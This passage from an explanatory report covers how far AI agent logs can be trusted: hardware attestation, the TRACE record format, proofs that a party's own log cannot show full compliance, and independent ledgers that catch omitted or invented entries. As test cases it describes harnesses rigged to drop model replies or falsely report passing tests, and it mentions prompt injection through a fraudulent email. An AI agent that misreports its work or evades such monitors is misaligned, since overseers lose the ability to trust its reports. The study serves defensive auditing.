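The public key digest in the third step also prevents an attacker from presenting a valid report from a genuine protected area while the reader is connected to a different machine.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the result of hardware attestation as proof that the program is running as expected, even though the reader cannot inspect the machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) claims only that the reader has evidence that the machine launched with the approved software. The strength of that evidence depends on the chip's design, whether the expected values are current and how far one trusts the manufacturer.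 A match with those values is of little use unless somebody has read the approved program and knows what it does. For example, if the program takes the clerk's name from the login, attestation will not stop it from recording the wrong name when someone else is at the keyboard.

Measuring a program is different from judging what an agent does with it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) notes that attestation has traditionally concerned the state of the platform. The paper's system, AEGIS, attests whether the agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorized job. That is closer to what the clerk's manager wants to know, but someone must first turn the job into limits that a program can check.

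### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for attested records of AI agents. OPAQUE, which sells products based on protected processor areas, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. They introduced it in June 2026. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to the foundation.

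TRACE mostly combines existing standards. The IETF's RATS architecture of 2023 supplies the roles in an attestation, and its 2025 standard for attestation tokens, EAT, supplies the format. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) likewise combines RATS with packages of evidence about an agent's actions. The sample record in AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026), the specification's project page, has these fields:

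| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `eat_profile`, `iat` | Version of the format and time of issue |
| `subject` | Identity of the agent, in the sample a payments processor |
| `model` | The model's provider, name and version, and a digest of its weights |
| `runtime` | Type of chip, the measurement, and a link for checking it |
| `policy` | Digest and version of the rules on tool calls, and whether the software enforces them |
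| `data_class` | Sensitivity label for the data, here "confidential" |
| `tool_transcript` | Digest of the list of tool calls, and their number |
| `build_provenance` | The software's builder, its digest and its level under SLSA, the framework for secure builds |
| `appraisal` | The party that checked the attestation, its verdict and the policy it applied |
| `transparency` | Link to an entry in a public append-only log |
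| `cnf` | Public key tied to the one that signs the record |

AgenTrust presents such a record as cryptographic proof that an agent ran under a specific policy, in verified hardware, on data with a given classification, using identified tools. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, went further, saying that wide use of TRACE would let people set limits on agents and "prove what they actually did", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026).

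What these protections establish depends on where each value comes from. The processor produces the measurement itself. A person or program assigned the sensitivity label, so a reader can verify that it hasn't changed but not that it was right. The sample also names a model from Anthropic and gives a digest of its weights. Software that only reaches such a model over the network has no weights to hash, so it would have to take that digest from the provider. The sample's dates also disagree, since its time of issue works out to 23 June 2025 but its link to the public log is dated a year later. A signature over both dates would still verify, although the error is harmless in an example.

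AgenTrust's *cMCP* (2026), a reference implementation, is a gateway between an agent and its tools that shows what a TRACE record can cover in practice. When it starts in a protected area, the hardware report includes a measurement of its code, settings and rules. It checks each tool call against the rules, then allows it, blocks it or removes parts of it, and adds the call and the decision to a hash chain. By default it issues one signed record at the end of the session. The operator can't rebuild the chain and sign it again, because the private key stays in the protected area.

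For the invoice, the gateway's record would show that the agent called the payment tool and that the rules allowed the call. Its entries give the tool's name, the class of data and the decision, so they wouldn't include the account number. A reader needs more than the signature to judge the record, because the gateway can run without special hardware, in which case it signs the record but no chip attests to the key. The record's policy field also matters, because the gateway has a mode that logs violations but lets the calls through.

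Siddique (2026) also works for OPAQUE but is more careful than Fulkerson. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, he says that an attestation shows which code and policy the hardware measured, but not whether the policy was the right one. The gateway's record also doesn't cover what happens inside the tool server, which lies outside the protected area. If a mail server wrongly marked the thief's email as verified, the error would carry over into an attested record. As of July 2026, the developers were still working on entering each record in a public log. Until they finish, readers can't use such a log to detect whether the company has withheld the record of an awkward session.

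Physical access is a further weakness. Siddique cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers used a device that cost less than $1,000 to extract the attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for a program that never ran. This is a serious problem for the supplier if the paying company keeps the server on its own premises, because the party the supplier distrusts then has physical access to the machine. If the company rents the server from a cloud provider, the supplier has to worry instead about whether someone at the provider would help the company cheat.

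### The lying publisher problem

Attestation often happens only when a program starts, so it would miss an attacker who takes control of the program an hour later. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public review draft from the research organisation MITRE, proposes repeating the checks for as long as the program runs. Software inside or next to the protected area compares the hardware, the installed programs and the running system with approved values, and gives a verdict. Another component, the publisher, sends the verdicts to the organisations that rely on them.

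This creates what the draft calls the "lying publisher problem". A compromised publisher could hold back a failure, resend an old pass or alter the evidence. The remedies resemble those for a hash chain. The evidence is signed with keys that the publisher doesn't have, so the publisher can't forge it. Each message has a higher number than the last, and the recipient rejects repeats. If no message arrives within a set period, the recipient stops trusting the machine. This guards against withheld messages, much as an anchor guards against records missing from the end of a chain. The verdicts also go into a public append-only log, such as the one Sigstore keeps for software signatures, and a mismatch between that log and the publisher's messages shows that the publisher lied.

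The draft recommends a waiting period of twice the reporting interval, so with reports every five minutes, a recipient could still trust a failed machine for about ten minutes. The public log works only if somebody compares it with the messages.

The remedies all assume that the verdicts are trustworthy. Spina and colleagues warn that if someone tampers with the component that makes the comparisons, it could issue false passes with valid signatures. They suggest including a digest of the component's settings in the evidence so that another party can check those too. They also say that this kind of attestation cannot detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads. If the thief's email leads the agent to pay the wrong account, every check still passes because the chip is genuine and the software is the approved version.

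## Whether the record is complete

A log is complete when it has an entry for every event of a given kind. To check this, someone has to specify the kind of event, the period and the boundary. "Every payment the agent sent through the company's bank connection in March" specifies all three. A log can be complete for those payments and still omit most of the emails the agent read before making them.

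NovaFabric records what crosses the edge of the agent's process: model calls, tool calls, approvals, and effects on files and the network. Seyedkazemi Ardebili deliberately leaves out the model's internal reasoning, so even a perfect NovaFabric record would not contain it.

Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. They describe six claims as common among companies that run agents, including "Every external action is logged" and "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." Neither of these gives a period or names a record that an outsider could check. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, but it doesn't identify the records that would settle a particular claim.

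An existing entry can also lack the field that matters. AIMS, an IETF draft on identity for AI agents, lists seven minimum fields for an audit entry. Zhao and colleagues point out that these include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields could record the invoice payment without the account number.

Financial auditors check that recorded payments occurred by picking payments in the company's books and looking for them on the bank statement. To check that the books are complete, they work in the other direction, from the bank statement to the books, because they can't find a missing entry by picking from the entries that are there.

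### What a valid PROV record can leave out

*Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) sets out rules for checking a PROV record. For example, an activity can't use an entity before something has generated it, and nothing can be both an entity and an activity. The paper calls a record that passes "valid" and compares validity to consistency in logic. All the statements in a valid record fit some possible history, but the record can still leave out things that happened.

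A valid record can omit a lot. For example, an association line may identify the plan that an activity followed but not the agent that followed it. The relation `wasInformedBy` links two activities through an item that the record need not identify. In a W3C example, a driver pays a fine as a result of a government agency's traffic enforcement, and the ticket that connects the two activities is only implied.

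Most blank fields stand for a value that exists but is unknown. The hyphen in `used(ex:pay, ex:email, -)` therefore means that the agent used the email at some unrecorded time. The hyphen in `wasAssociatedWith(ex:pay, ex:payagent, -)` is an exception because it replaces a plan. Either the agent had no plan or the writer didn't identify it, and a reader can't tell which.

A checking program may also add statements that the recorded ones imply. From the delegation line in the invoice record, it can infer that the clerk and the agent both took part in some activity. It infers nothing about where the email came from, because the record mentions the email only as an input. If the record declared the email with a line such as `entity(ex:email)`, the program could infer that some activity had produced it. Cheney and colleagues limited this inference to declared items because otherwise every inferred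 item would need a producer, that producer would need something to start it, and the program would never finish. These inferences can't reveal a missing second email, because nothing in the record implies that there was one.

*Semantics of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, 2013) proves that a record is valid exactly when some possible history satisfies every statement in it. Deleting statements from a valid record therefore never makes it invalid, since a history that satisfies eight statements also satisfies any seven of them. Someone could delete the email from the invoice record, then the register, then everything else, and the record would remain valid at every step, even when empty.

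Deleting a line can even make an invalid record valid. Cheney gives the example of two lines that start the same activity at different times. They are valid by themselves but become invalid if a third line declares the activity, because a declared activity can have only one start time. Deleting the declaration would hide the conflict. Klyne (2012) raised a related problem on the PROV working group's mailing list. Someone whose record may be incomplete might detect some violations of the rules but can't be sure of having found them all.

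PROV lets a writer declare a collection empty, and the record is invalid if another statement gives that collection a member. PROV has no similar way to state that an activity used only the listed inputs.

### Why a party's own log can't prove that it always complied

Suppose the company claims that every payment its agent made in March had a manager's approval. Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim like this. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one payment broke the policy. If the violation is a missing approval, the approval log must be complete for the relevant period, since otherwise a manager may have approved the payment without the approval being logged. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every payment and that each one complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing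 record.

Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor can never reach "supported" from the company's own records alone. Their model has four parts:

- The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it didn't take.
- An independent writer is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge its records.
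- A world is one possible history of the period, including the records left behind.
- A rule reads some of the records and returns a verdict. It is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

**Lemma 1.** Suppose a claim is true in one world and false in another, and the records available to a sound rule are the same in both. Then the rule returns "undecidable" in both worlds.

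*Proof.* The rule's verdict depends only on the records, which are identical in both worlds, so the verdict is the same in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true, which leaves only "undecidable".

For example, in one case the agent makes two approved payments and the harness logs both. In another, the agent also makes a third payment without approval, and the harness leaves it out. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log can't tell whether the agent made the third payment.

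**Corollary 1.** Suppose that, in every world, the audited party could have taken one more action that broke the policy without changing the independent records that a sound rule reads. Then the rule never returns "supported".

*Proof.* Suppose the rule returns "supported" in some world. If the claim is false there, the rule isn't sound. If the claim is true, make a second world by adding an action that breaks the policy and that the party leaves out of its own records. The party's records are unchanged, and by assumption so are the independent ones. The claim is true in the first world and false in the second, so by Lemma 1 the rule returns "undecidable" in both, which contradicts the assumption that it returns "supported" in the first.

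A rule based only on the party's own log always meets the condition in Corollary 1, because it uses no independent records that could change.

**Corollary 3.** Under the same condition, signatures, hash chains and independently held anchors of the party's entries can't justify "supported" either.

*Proof.* An action without an entry changes none of the party's signatures, digests or anchors, so the records are still the same in the two worlds of the previous proof.

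In the toy hash chain, if the agent had made a second payment that the harness never logged, the chain would still end in 92 and match the anchor. Adding a signed entry saying the log is complete wouldn't help, because the company could add the same entry whether or not the agent had made that payment.

Disproving a claim of full compliance takes much less evidence than proving it. One payment is enough if a complete and independent log of approvals contains no approval for it. A company's own log can therefore help to disprove its claim, but can't prove it by itself.

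### Testing the assumptions

The assumption that the audited party never invents an entry is unrealistic. A faulty harness could log a payment that never went out, or a company could add a payment to its log to hide missing money. Corollaries 1 and 3 still hold without the assumption, because the party could still leave out an action and produce the same records. But contradiction becomes harder, because an entry in the company's log would no longer prove that the payment happened. The auditor would need the bank's record as well.

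An auditor also has to assume that the details of each entry are correct. Suppose the agent makes an approved payment of 420 euros and the harness logs it as 4,200. An auditor who searches a complete log of approvals will find none for 4,200 euros and may wrongly report a violation.

Whether a writer is independent depends on who is asking. Zhao and colleagues count a mail gateway or an authorization server as independent if a different team from the agent's runs it. That may be enough for the clerk's manager, but to the supplier, both teams belong to the party being audited. A gateway with hardware attestation could be independent even if the company runs it, provided the company can't change what the gateway records. The gateway would also have to be the agent's only route to the bank. If the agent had a second set of bank credentials, it could make a payment that bypassed the gateway,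 and Corollary 1 would apply again.

The proof is also about certainty. A sound rule can never be wrong, but people often rely on evidence that only makes a mistake unlikely. Financial auditors check samples and ignore errors too small to matter, and Zhao and colleagues leave both practices aside. A log that shows no violations may still be some evidence of compliance. Let p be the probability that the agent broke the policy in March, and q the probability that the log would show no sign of it if so. If a month without violations always produces a clean log, the probability of a violation after reading a clean log is

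pq / (pq + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability of a violation before reading the log, p, is 1 per cent. If the probability that the log would hide a violation, q, is 80 per cent, a clean log reduces the probability of a violation only to 0.8 per cent. If q is 5 per cent, because of an occasional fault, a clean log reduces it to 0.05 per cent. The clean log is the same in both cases, so the reader can't use it to work out q. One way to estimate q is to compare the log with a record kept outside the harness, a remedy that Dai and colleagues have measured.

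### How data-lineage systems lose edges

Many gaps are accidental and result from how a system collects its edges. OpenLineage is a standard for describing data-processing jobs, their runs, and the datasets they read and write. Apache Atlas is a catalogue of a company's data that can trace lineage down to individual columns. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that both record lineage at a coarser level than an agent's individual model and tool calls, and rely on the catalogue being trustworthy.

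Data-lineage systems can collect edges by reading queries, instrumenting jobs or asking people to enter them:

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading query text | A program analyses a database query to work out which tables and columns feed into others | Work done outside the database, and the contents of functions that the query calls |
| Instrumenting jobs | The software running a job reports what the job read and wrote | Jobs run by other software, and files that the job's own code opens |
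| Manual entry | A person adds the edge to the catalogue | Anything people forget, and changes since the last update |

Even a short pipeline can fall between these methods. Suppose the company rebuilds its supplier register every night in three steps:

```
import job:       signup_forms                -> suppliers_raw
fix_accounts.py:  suppliers_raw, corrections  -> suppliers_clean
database query:   suppliers_clean, contracts  -> supplier_register
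```

The first step, the import job, is instrumented, and the lineage system can read the text of the last step, the database query. The middle step is a script that replaces old account numbers with new ones from a spreadsheet called `corrections`. An engineer set it to run on another server, and nobody has instrumented it or added it to the graph by hand, so the graph contains only the first and last steps.

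If an auditor finds a wrong account number in the register and traces it back, the trail ends at `suppliers_clean`, which looks like an original source because the record doesn't show the sign-up forms or the spreadsheet behind it. An engineer who traces forwards from `suppliers_raw` before changing its format would find nothing that depends on it, and could then break the register.

The auditor might notice that `suppliers_clean` must have come from somewhere, but a missing input can be harder to spot. Suppose someone instruments the script, but the recorder captures only its use of database tables. The graph now connects `suppliers_raw` to `suppliers_clean`, and the chain looks unbroken. But it still omits the spreadsheet, which may be where a thief's account number got in.

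An agent that can run commands creates similar gaps. The harness may log a single call that runs a script, but not the files the script opens or the websites it contacts.

### How a record can state its own gaps

A recorder can't list events it has no way of detecting, but it can list required evidence that it didn't receive. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that does this. The runtime sits between an agent and the files, programs and outside services it uses. Each type of protected operation has a contract specifying the kinds of evidence, called roles, that its record needs. These may include the tool call, the decision to allow it, the outside service's response and an audit entry. An operation's record is complete if it has all the required roles and the links between them. If not, the runtime identifies what is missing, and an auditor needs that information to explain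 an "undecidable" verdict. The SLSA framework also has completeness rules.

For each model call, Agent libOS also keeps a manifest of the stored items it included in the prompt or left out, with reasons. For example, it may have left out an item because the agent didn't have permission to read it or the prompt didn't have room for it. The manifest also shows whether each included item was copied word for word, condensed or cut short.

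If an email in the agent's memory withdrew the supplier's change of account but did not fit in the prompt, the manifest would list the email as omitted for lack of space, so an auditor would know to read it.

A crash can leave a different kind of gap. If an ordinary harness stops after sending a payment but before logging the result, its log may not show the payment, and a restarted agent may pay again. Agent libOS records the intended payment before it contacts the bank. If it crashes before recording an outcome, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not automatically repeat the payment. Under Zhang's rule, a missing response, a timeout or a crash is never evidence that nothing happened. After a restart, the runtime can look for a receipt from the bank if the operation's contract provides for this. If it can't establish what happened, the outcome stays unknown.

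Zhang tested the system on 33 scripted tasks, in which the agent performed 119 actions with outside effects. The audit records covered all 119 actions. In a separate set of six crash tests, the simulated outside service kept its own ledger, so Zhang could check for repeated operations. The system passed all six tests and sent no operation twice.

These safeguards cover only operations that go through the runtime. An agent with permission to run a general-purpose program may be able to use it to act on the computer directly, and Zhang does not claim to protect against this. If that program made a payment, the runtime could record that the program had run, but it would have no separate record of the payment and no list of the evidence the payment required, so nothing would appear to be missing. A database administrator could also delete an operation's whole record, including the list of what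 it should contain. A supplier who distrusts the company would therefore still be relying on the company's own log when using an Agent libOS record. The supplier could ask for anything the record lists as missing, but a record with no listed gaps would not rule out other payments by the agent.

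## Checking the record against one written independently

Auditors use bank statements to find payments missing from a company's books. The bank is a second writer, meaning a recorder that the audited party does not control and that keeps its own account of the same events.

An agent's own log can't prove that it is complete, so Dai and colleagues built a second writer that keeps a separate record of what the agent does, and measured how much this adds. Their title, *Hearsay*, refers to the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct, and they call a record hearsay if only its writer backs it up.

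### What deployed harnesses keep

Dai and colleagues first audited sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and SWE-agent. A language model read each framework's source code and had to quote the file and line behind every verdict. None of the frameworks keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it, and the other thirteen don't keep even that. A model from another company also found no independently checkable record in any framework. People re-judged a sample of the audit's other verdicts but not these, so the finding rests on language models' reading of the code.

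The researchers then tested whether a hash chain would expose false records written by the harness itself. They added one to aider, a harness for coding agents, and made aider write false records in 28 runs. In half of the runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because it only detects changes made after the harness writes a record.

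Harnesses also lose entries even when nobody interferes with them. The dropped tool calls described earlier are common in SWE-agent. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified 28 times with GPT-5.5, and 19 of the saved records lacked at least one call that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing. The model had sent 21 of the missing calls alongside other calls in a single reply, and 14 had an argument that the harness does not accept. The other two are unexplained.

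The size of the problem depends on the model as well as the harness. An automated check, which catches 15 of those 19 records, found misleading SWE-agent records in 12 of 28 runs with DeepSeek V4 and 4 of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. A company that switches models could therefore start losing more of its log without changing the harness. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

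### What readers can tell from a record

If only the harness writes the record, a careful reader might still notice that something is wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. Eight tasks used small programs that recreated faults from real incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The researchers later repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 and did 84 more with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

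Three language models then acted as readers. Each received the record of one run and two documents from outside the harness: the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end of it. Each model had to list the agent's steps, name the fault in the program and say whether anyone had altered the record, quoting the passages it relied on.

On the first set of runs, Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91 per cent of cases, DeepSeek V4 in 81 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74 per cent. When given only the final code, none of the three did so in more than 17 per cent. Five human readers, by majority vote, named the fault in 11 of 14 runs.

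They were much worse at judging their own evidence. A program labelled each quoted passage by its author and counted it as corroborated if it was anything other than the agent's own words. This is a lenient standard, since it includes tool output that the harness filed. The readers also labelled their own quotations:

| Reader | Corroborated, by its own account | Corroborated, by the program | Overrating |
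|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% | 18 points |
| DeepSeek V4 | 94% | 48% | 46 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 points |

Only 16 to 22 per cent of the quotations came from the two outside documents. Between 4 and 15 per cent did not appear in the material at all. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues predicted that Sonnet 5 would again overrate its evidence by at least 10 points, and it did so by 30. Five people who checked 100 of the program's labels agreed with 82.

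To find out whether readers notice tampering, the researchers made copies of 115 records and removed, changed or added one entry in each. They refined the method until Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could no longer reliably pick out the altered one. Then they gave the readers one version at a time:

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
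| DeepSeek V4 | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught more alterations largely because it flagged more records overall, altered or not. Sonnet 5 had the best balance between catching alterations and avoiding false alarms, and the size of the alteration made little difference to its performance. The researchers had removed the clues that Sonnet 5 could see, which may have lowered its score a little, but it did no better on the pairs it had told apart when shown them side by side.

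Omissions were especially hard to spot. When asked whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet 5 said no for 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also for 5 of 13 faithful ones. It flagged all 14 records with the invented test report. But when the researchers asked only what had happened in those runs, as a manager does when asking a model to summarise a log, it quoted the invented text as the agent's own report every time.

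### How to compare two accounts of a run

A harness can write anything in its log, but it still has to call the model and act on the computer. Dai and colleagues independently record activity at these two points. A proxy relays traffic between the harness and the model and copies every request and reply. A separate monitor logs each process that starts and each file that changes. Both write to an append-only ledger outside the harness, protected by a hash chain and public timestamps. Another small program copies the harness's own record as it grows, so that later edits show up.

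A program then compares the two accounts in both directions. Entries in the ledger but not in the record are omissions. Entries in the record but not in the ledger are inventions or alterations. For the invoice, a comparison might look like this:

```
ledger                     harness record
open first email           open first email        match
open second email          -                       omitted
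pay 4,200 EUR              pay 4,200 EUR           match
-                          "sender verified"       invented
```

The program needs a short rule for dividing each harness's record into comparable pieces. It also needs a list of exemptions for text that the harness itself legitimately writes, such as an error message it shows the model. The rest of the system is about 230 lines of code.

Simply giving readers the ledger helped much less. On the first set of runs, it changed their success in naming the fault by no more than two points. More of their quotations came from outside the harness, but many of these were still the agent's own words. The ledger can show that the agent said the tests had passed, but not that they did. Dai and colleagues did not ask the readers to use the ledger to look for alterations.

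### What the comparison found

The comparison caught all 28 of aider's deliberately false records. Its results on the altered copies depend on how closely the test resembled a real audit:

| Runs | How the test worked | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The program could also see the unaltered original | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4 | One record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the original exemptions |
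| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | One record at a time, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The DeepSeek runs tested the program on new records, but its low false-alarm count depends on exemptions the researchers added after reading those records. With only the three exemptions they had named beforehand, the program flagged 37 of the 115 clean records, and the additions reduced that to one. Most of the 37 were flagged because the harness had saved the run's last tool output but never sent it to the model, which is harmless. The additions were reasonable, but a rule adjusted to fit a set of records will naturally do well on them.

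For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues therefore committed to every rule and exemption before the first run. The comparison found all 19 invented entries, 16 of 17 changed ones and 29 of 30 omissions. It also found missing entries in 15 of the 84 clean records, but SWE-agent really had dropped those tool calls, so they don't count as false alarms. To check that the rules weren't too loose to flag anything, the researchers also compared 199 clean records with the ledgers of the wrong runs, and the program flagged all of them.

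They later extended this test to the other two harnesses and again found no false alarms, for a total of 0 of 140 across all five. The comparison caught 52 of 56 alterations, but five of those 52 catches depend on a correction to the scoring. The script they had registered in advance could not properly read one harness's database, so it credited the comparison with catching three of eight omissions instead of all eight. In separate tests against deliberate evasion, they found one gap in the checks and closed it.

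A harness can also give the model false results. If it reports a failed test as passed to both the model and the log, the copy of the model traffic contains the same false result. Dai and colleagues set up a harness to do this in 14 runs, 11 of which had a failed test to misreport. The monitor's record of how the test process ended exposed all 11 misreports, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. The second writer therefore needs to watch the computer as well as the model traffic.

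Whoever runs the ledger could still alter it. In a dispute with the supplier, the company would be running it and could rewrite it to match its own log. But the model's provider may have its own copies of the calls. The researchers retrieved these copies for all 708 calls in the 84 runs, and each was identical to the ledger's. Using them in place of the ledger's copies gave the same findings on every run. But for the two harnesses added later, the provider returned only about three quarters of the calls. The researchers also retrieved the 708 copies within 24 hours, whereas an auditor who arrives months later could get them only if the provider still had them.

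The system adds little overhead. The proxy adds about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, but it took up 2.78 times as much. This is because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step, and the copying program keeps each version.

The comparison cannot fully check the last tool output of a run. That output never goes back to the model, so the ledger has only the exit code of the process that produced it. The one changed entry that the comparison missed in the GPT-5.5 test was a final output. The comparison also doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes. All the runs were programming tasks of seven minutes or less, with a single operator. An agent that pays invoices acts mainly through messages to a bank, so a log of processes and files would reveal less about it, and the bank's own records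 would matter more.

### What a clean result is worth

An auditor can extend the earlier calculation for a clean log to a check that sometimes raises false alarms. If p is the share of records that someone has altered, d the share of those that the check detects and f its false-alarm rate, the probability that a record is altered even though it passed is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Nobody knows what share of records are altered, so suppose it is 10 per cent, or 100 out of 1,000. Sonnet 5, which detects 49 per cent of alterations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of unaltered records, would pass 51 of the altered records and 855 of the 900 unaltered ones. The chance that a record it passes is altered is therefore 51 in 906, or about 5.6 per cent, which is roughly half the original 10 per cent. Gemini's approval would reduce the chance to 2.8 per cent, but Gemini would also wrongly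 flag 378 of the 900 unaltered records.

The two-way comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 records were altered, it would pass about three of the altered records and all 900 others. About 0.3 per cent of the records it passed would then be altered.

The two results are not strictly comparable, because the readers' rates come from the Sonnet 5 runs and the comparison's from the GPT-5.5 runs. The comparison caught 98 of the 115 altered copies that the readers saw, which would give 1.6 per cent if there were no false alarms. Access to the originals helped the program in that test, but running the comparison in only one direction on SWE-agent's records hurt its performance. Those records account for 15 of the 17 misses.

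The comparison raised no false alarms in 84 records, but it could still raise some in others. A check with a true false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising none in 84 records. At that rate, the figure for a record that passes hardly changes, but about a quarter of the flagged records would be false alarms. An auditor should therefore look at what the comparison found before accusing anyone.

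### The operating system as a second writer

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs have to go through it to open a file, start another program or use the network, so it is a natural place to record these events. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, which records them on Linux in an extended form of PROV. It represents processes as activities, and files and network packets as entities.

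CamFlow uses hooks that Linux provides for security software. The kernel calls these hooks whenever a program tries to access something. CamFlow runs after the other security checks, so it doesn't record attempts that they block. According to *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018), which builds on CamFlow, this position lets CamFlow observe all flows of information between processes and the objects that the kernel manages. Recording everything made compiling the Linux kernel 2 per cent slower, a simulated mail server 11 per cent slower and, in the worst case, a database operation 22 per cent slower.

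A kernel recorder could close the gap in the supplier register, where a script took account numbers from a spreadsheet that the lineage system never recorded. If the recorder had been on that server, it would have logged the script opening the file. But like the Linux prototype by Braun and colleagues, it doesn't show which inputs mattered. It would link the invoice payment to the request, the register and the email alike, so it would add nothing to the usage lines already in the record. Users can also set CamFlow to record less to save space, but Pasquier and colleagues warn that the record may then be incomplete.

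Later systems apply the idea to AI agents. In a test of *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program then read it. A conventional trace from the agent's software contained nothing about the second program, but the kernel record connected the two in every trial. The slowdown was 0.2 to 3.5 per cent. The system has no access to the meaning of prompts, misses some ways of reading and writing files, and loses its file labels after a restart.

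*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also captures the model traffic, reading it just before encryption and just after decryption. It matches the model's replies to later actions by timing, by which process started which, and by text that appears in both. It slowed three programming tasks by 2.9 per cent on average. Dai and colleagues call it the closest earlier system to theirs. Their own system adds a comparison with the harness's record, so that the captured data can be used to check that record.

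Matching by time fails if the agent schedules a job for later, because the operating system starts the job long after the model's reply. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead attach a label for the model interaction to each file the agent writes, and the label passes to any program that later opens the file. This method worked in two case studies and slowed programs by up to 8 per cent, but the researchers have not yet measured how often it makes a false link or misses a real one.

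All of these systems assume the kernel is trustworthy, but whoever administers the machine can usually replace the kernel. A supplier would therefore want hardware attestation showing which kernel the company's server was running. Pasquier and colleagues suggest such attestation for cases where the record might be used as evidence in court.

### Gateways and receiving services

A gateway is a better place to record emails and payments because it handles the message itself. In the email example constructed by Zhao and colleagues, the authorization server logs a person's approval of one message at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logs its delivery at 10:02:15. The gateway also hashes the attachment, and this hash matches the ones in the approval and the agent's log. Three separately written records therefore agree on what the agent sent and to whom.

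To match records, an auditor also needs a way to tell which entries belong together. For another email in the same example, the agent's log lacks the identifier that links its entry to the others, and the authorization server has lost its log for that hour. The auditor can't tell whether anyone approved the email, even though the gateway's record is intact.

The company usually runs the gateway too. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, therefore proposes that the service on the other end should write the record. In the invoice example this would be the bank. His protocol, Sello, works like this:

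1. The agent presents a signed authorization token, which contains a public key belonging to the agent's owner.
2. The bank checks the token and either makes the payment or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with the time, the result, and digests of the request it received and the response it gave.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it with its own and publishes it in a public append-only log.
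5. The owner finds the receipts for that token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

If the harness log gives a different account number from the one the bank received, the digests won't match. The company can't forge a receipt without the bank's signing key. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about half a millisecond, not counting the time to send it to the log, and produced less than half a kilobyte of data.

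Sello can't record an action that involves no participating service, and a dishonest service could sign a false receipt. Zhang makes a similar point about Agent libOS: complete evidence doesn't prove that the outside provider behaved honestly. The set of receipts may also be incomplete. If the public log holds twenty receipts but returns only ten, those ten will still pass every check. An owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having services publish to several logs. The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

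The design also suits the clerk's manager better than the supplier. The company owns the agent, so only the company can decrypt the receipts, and it could show the supplier some and withhold others. In a dispute, the supplier would do better with a statement that the bank sends directly to an auditor both sides accept.

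## What build attestations prove about software and models

An agent's harness and the programs that check its log usually depend on packages that strangers wrote and published. If one of those packages contains malicious code, the agent may pay the wrong account and the log may not show it. Software developers had this problem before agents existed. They attach provenance records to packages so users can find out where a file came from, but attackers have since found ways around those records.

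### One package from source to user

The software supply chain is the series of steps between writing code and running it. Suppose the payment agent's harness uses a small package called `account-check` to catch mistyped bank account numbers. The package reaches the company like this:

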